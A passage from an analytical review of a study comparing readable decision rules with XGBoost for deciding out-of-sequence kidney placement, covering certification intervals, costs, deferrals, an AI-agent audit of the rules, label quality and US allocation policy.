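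A model *certifies* an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of 2/3, and otherwise it abstains. The system acts if both models certify the same action, or if one certifies an action and the other abstains. It defers the kidney if both abstain or they certify opposite actions.

For kidneys with a KDPI above 90.5%, scarring in more than 20% of their filtering units and damage to their blood vessels, the tree's interval is 3.2% to 6.7% and the forest rule's is 2.3% to 5.7%. Even at 6.7%, the average loss is 0.93 units for keeping the kidney on the list and 0.03 for placing it out of sequence, so both models certify out-of-sequence placement.

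A second kidney has a good KDPI of at most 41.5% and an acceptable level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when kidneys work badly. But a biopsy found fibrosis, another kind of scarring, in at least 10% of the tissue. The tree's interval runs from 48.6% to 71.0%, and no forest rule applies. At 48.6%, leaving the list has the lower loss (0.24 against 0.51), but at 71.0%, staying on it does (0.29 against 0.36), so the system defers this kidney.

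Like the intervals for violence risk scores, these describe the average of a group, not its members. A high share of certified decisions is therefore poor evidence that the decisions are good. For example, a tree with no splits would have a single leaf containing all 21,573 kidneys set aside for estimating the intervals, with an acceptance rate of 65.5% and a 99% interval from 64.6% to 66.3%. The whole interval is below 2/3, so the tree would certify every kidney for out-of-sequence placement. Its average cost would be about 0.33, two and a half times XGBoost's.

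### What the readable rules cost

The readable rules decided 93.5% of the test kidneys, and the system deferred the other 6.5%. The table groups the decisions by which models certified them and compares the system with XGBoost in each group.

| Certified by | Kidneys | Accuracy, system | Accuracy, XGBoost | Cost, system | Cost, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 17,121 | 0.849 | 0.853 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
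| Tree only | 1,689 | 0.565 | 0.658 | 0.287 | 0.224 |
| Forest rules only | 1,371 | 0.606 | 0.653 | 0.267 | 0.222 |
| Neither, or in conflict | 1,393 | deferred | 0.704 | deferred | 0.202 |
| All kidneys | 21,574 | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.143 | 0.131 |

The two systems perform almost equally well on kidneys for which both readable models certify the same action. Most of these kidneys are clearly good or clearly bad. About two-thirds of the system's extra cost comes from the 14% of kidneys that only one model certified.

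Pollack and colleagues put the overall increase in cost at 9.1%. That figure includes the deferred kidneys, which XGBoost decided in both columns, so it understates the difference between the rules and XGBoost. For the 20,181 kidneys that the rules decided, weighting the costs in the table by the number of kidneys gives an average of 0.139 for the rules and 0.125 for XGBoost, an increase of about 11%. With the less rounded figures in the study's appendix, the increase is closer to 10%. Over the whole test set, the system with rules kept about 215 more kidneys on the list that none of the first 100 patients got than XGBoost alone did, and needlessly removed about 80 more.

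The tree-only accuracy of 0.565 understates the quality of the tree's decisions because it weights all errors equally. One of the tree's rules has an interval from 49.9% to 66.3%, so the tree certifies out-of-sequence placement for the kidneys that rule covers. If the true rate is 58%, this decision will count as wrong for 58% of those kidneys, but its average loss will be 0.29, compared with 0.42 for keeping them on the list.

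Cost is the fairer measure, and XGBoost's was still 22% lower on the tree-only kidneys. It must have separated kidneys that the tree had grouped under the same rule. This weakens the study's hypothesis that kidneys certified by one model may have more aleatoric uncertainty, which a more complex model could do little to reduce. At least some of the uncertainty evidently came from the tree's rules being too coarse.

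No doctor reviewed the deferred kidneys, so the study does not show how well the system would work with human reviewers. Based on its figures, reviewers would have to cut the average cost of the 1,393 deferred kidneys from 0.202 to about 0.02 to bring the system's total cost down to XGBoost's, which means making almost no mistakes.

A stricter version of the system looks more promising. It acts only when both models certify the same action, so it decides 79.4% of kidneys and defers 4,453. If XGBoost decides the deferred kidneys, the overall cost is 3.1% higher than with XGBoost alone. Reviewers who did about 9% better than XGBoost on those kidneys would close the gap. But they would have more than three times as many kidneys to review, often at short notice.

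XGBoost also decided every kidney, though it could have deferred those whose probabilities were closest to 2/3. Pollack and colleagues leave intervals for individual kidneys from such models to future work. XGBoost's cost of about 0.126 on the rule-decided kidneys excludes the kidneys that the rules deferred. If XGBoost had instead deferred the same number of its own least certain cases, its cost on the rest would probably have been lower. A comparison in which both systems defer equally often would therefore probably show a gap of more than 10%.

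### The language-model audit

An advantage of the rules is that a person can read all of them. There are 113 certified rules to check, after merging neighbouring leaves of the tree that lead to the same action. A doctor would want to question some of their conditions. One rule depends on whether the donor was shorter than 65 cm, which may stand in for being a small child, and another on whether the recorded state is California.

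Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 read the rules first. The agent chose 20 documents, mostly research papers, and compared the rules with them. It recommended retaining 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for 8. If an organisation followed this advice, the rules could still decide 81% of the test kidneys. The audit sent back 32% of the kidneys that only one model had certified and 10% of those that both models had certified.

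One of the eight rules covers kidneys with a KDPI of at most 43.5% and very high creatinine, from donors whose recorded cause of death was not lack of oxygen. Between 15.8% and 53.4% of such kidneys are placed with one of the first 100 patients, so the tree certifies out-of-sequence placement. The agent proposed keeping these kidneys on the list. Acute kidney injury, a sudden and often reversible loss of function, raises creatinine, and the agent cited studies in which kidneys from donors with this injury did not necessarily fail sooner after transplantation.

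Those studies give surgeons a good reason to accept more of these kidneys, but they are a weaker reason to keep the kidneys on the list, because the model predicts whether surgeons will accept a kidney, not how long it will last. If surgeons continue to refuse them, the reversal will waste kidneys. Even at the top of the interval, the expected loss is 0.47 for keeping a kidney on the list and 0.27 for placing it out of sequence. The cited studies also followed kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant, which may have been better than the ones they refused.

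The number of reversals is weak evidence of what an independent auditor would find. Pollack and colleagues had told the agent to prioritize rules that send kidneys out of sequence because of high creatinine, and six of the eight reversals it proposed concern those rules. The other two concern a threshold for scarring. The cited studies covered only kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, but the rules apply to much better kidneys. The agent wrote individual reasons for the eight reversals and several referrals, and handled the remaining rules in groups.

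Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory and say it still needs clinical validation. Existing tests of language models are a poor substitute for that validation. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (2025), which examines how these models allocate kidneys, calls current evaluations brittle and notes that there is often no universally correct answer.

A readable rule also needs inputs that somebody can verify, or nobody can check whether it was followed. *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), from OPTN, the network that writes the American allocation rules, reports an objection to a proposed policy for placing kidneys faster. The policy depended partly on how long a kidney had been in cold storage when an organisation first offered it out of sequence. Critics said the policy "would not be auditable" because the records could not reliably show that time.

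### Learning from past decisions

All these accuracies and costs measure agreement with what hospitals did. A surgeon may refuse a good kidney out of habit, and a model that predicts the refusal is scored as correct. Some labels are also guesses. For 23% of donors, the records show exactly one early acceptance but not which kidney it was for, so Pollack and colleagues inferred the labels from which kidneys reached a patient.

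A similar project for hearts uses patient deaths as its label. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a score with nine inputs that ranks patients by their risk of dying without a transplant. Its average AUC was 0.807, against 0.693 for the current six-level system. Deaths are a better standard than past allocation decisions, although the heart score has a different purpose, which is to identify who needs an organ most urgently.

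The study has no comparable evidence on what happens to kidneys after out-of-sequence placement. Pollack and colleagues excluded 16,056 kidneys whose donors had a recorded out-of-sequence placement, so that they could observe the normal sequence. Of the 2,738 test kidneys that had a KDPI below 85% and went unused, the system flagged 1,920 and XGBoost flagged 2,079. The difference of 159 kidneys is an upper limit on what the readable rules might lose, because nobody knows how many of the flagged kidneys another hospital would have taken.

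The removed kidneys matter more in recent years. Wilkerson's *AOOS Workgroup Update* (2025) reports that out-of-sequence allocation rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. Yu and colleagues found that for half of the donors with an out-of-sequence kidney, the other kidney went to a patient in sequence. Neither kidney quality nor timing seemed to explain the choice. By 2024, organisations typically abandoned the sequence around the 29th place on the list, long before the 100th. Written rules could make these decisions more consistent, but a model based on donor characteristics will have trouble predicting different outcomes for two kidneys from the same donor.

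The readable rules also help least with the kidneys for which organisations most often face the choice. *Impact of Cold Ischemia Time on Allograft Survival and Policy* found that 63% of the kidneys placed by faster routes under recent allocation rules had a KDPI between 35% and 85%, and only 7% had one above 85%. In the kidney system, both models certify the same action for 95% of kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, but for only about half of those with a KDPI between 60% and 70%.

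Conditions have changed since many of these decisions. The share of kidneys placed with one of the first 100 patients fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. The test set mixes both periods, so it does not show how the rules would perform on next year's kidneys. The tree's rule with the interval from 49.9% to 66.3% applies only to kidneys recovered by 2019, so no future kidney can match it. The KDPI formula has also excluded race and hepatitis C since October 2024 (*Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile*, 2026), so a cutoff of 43.5% on the old scale may not select the same kidneys on the new one.

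An organisation might not be allowed to follow the system's advice. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* states that such out-of-sequence placements generally break its policies, and that the federal provision on avoiding waste gives procurement organisations no authority to make them. It adds that the number of unused organs has risen along with out-of-sequence allocation. A decline in the quality of donated kidneys could have increased both, so this does not prove that the practice fails. But HRSA, the federal agency in charge, has halted work on a new allocation system until the network corrects its out-of-sequence practices, according to its *A Year in Review*.
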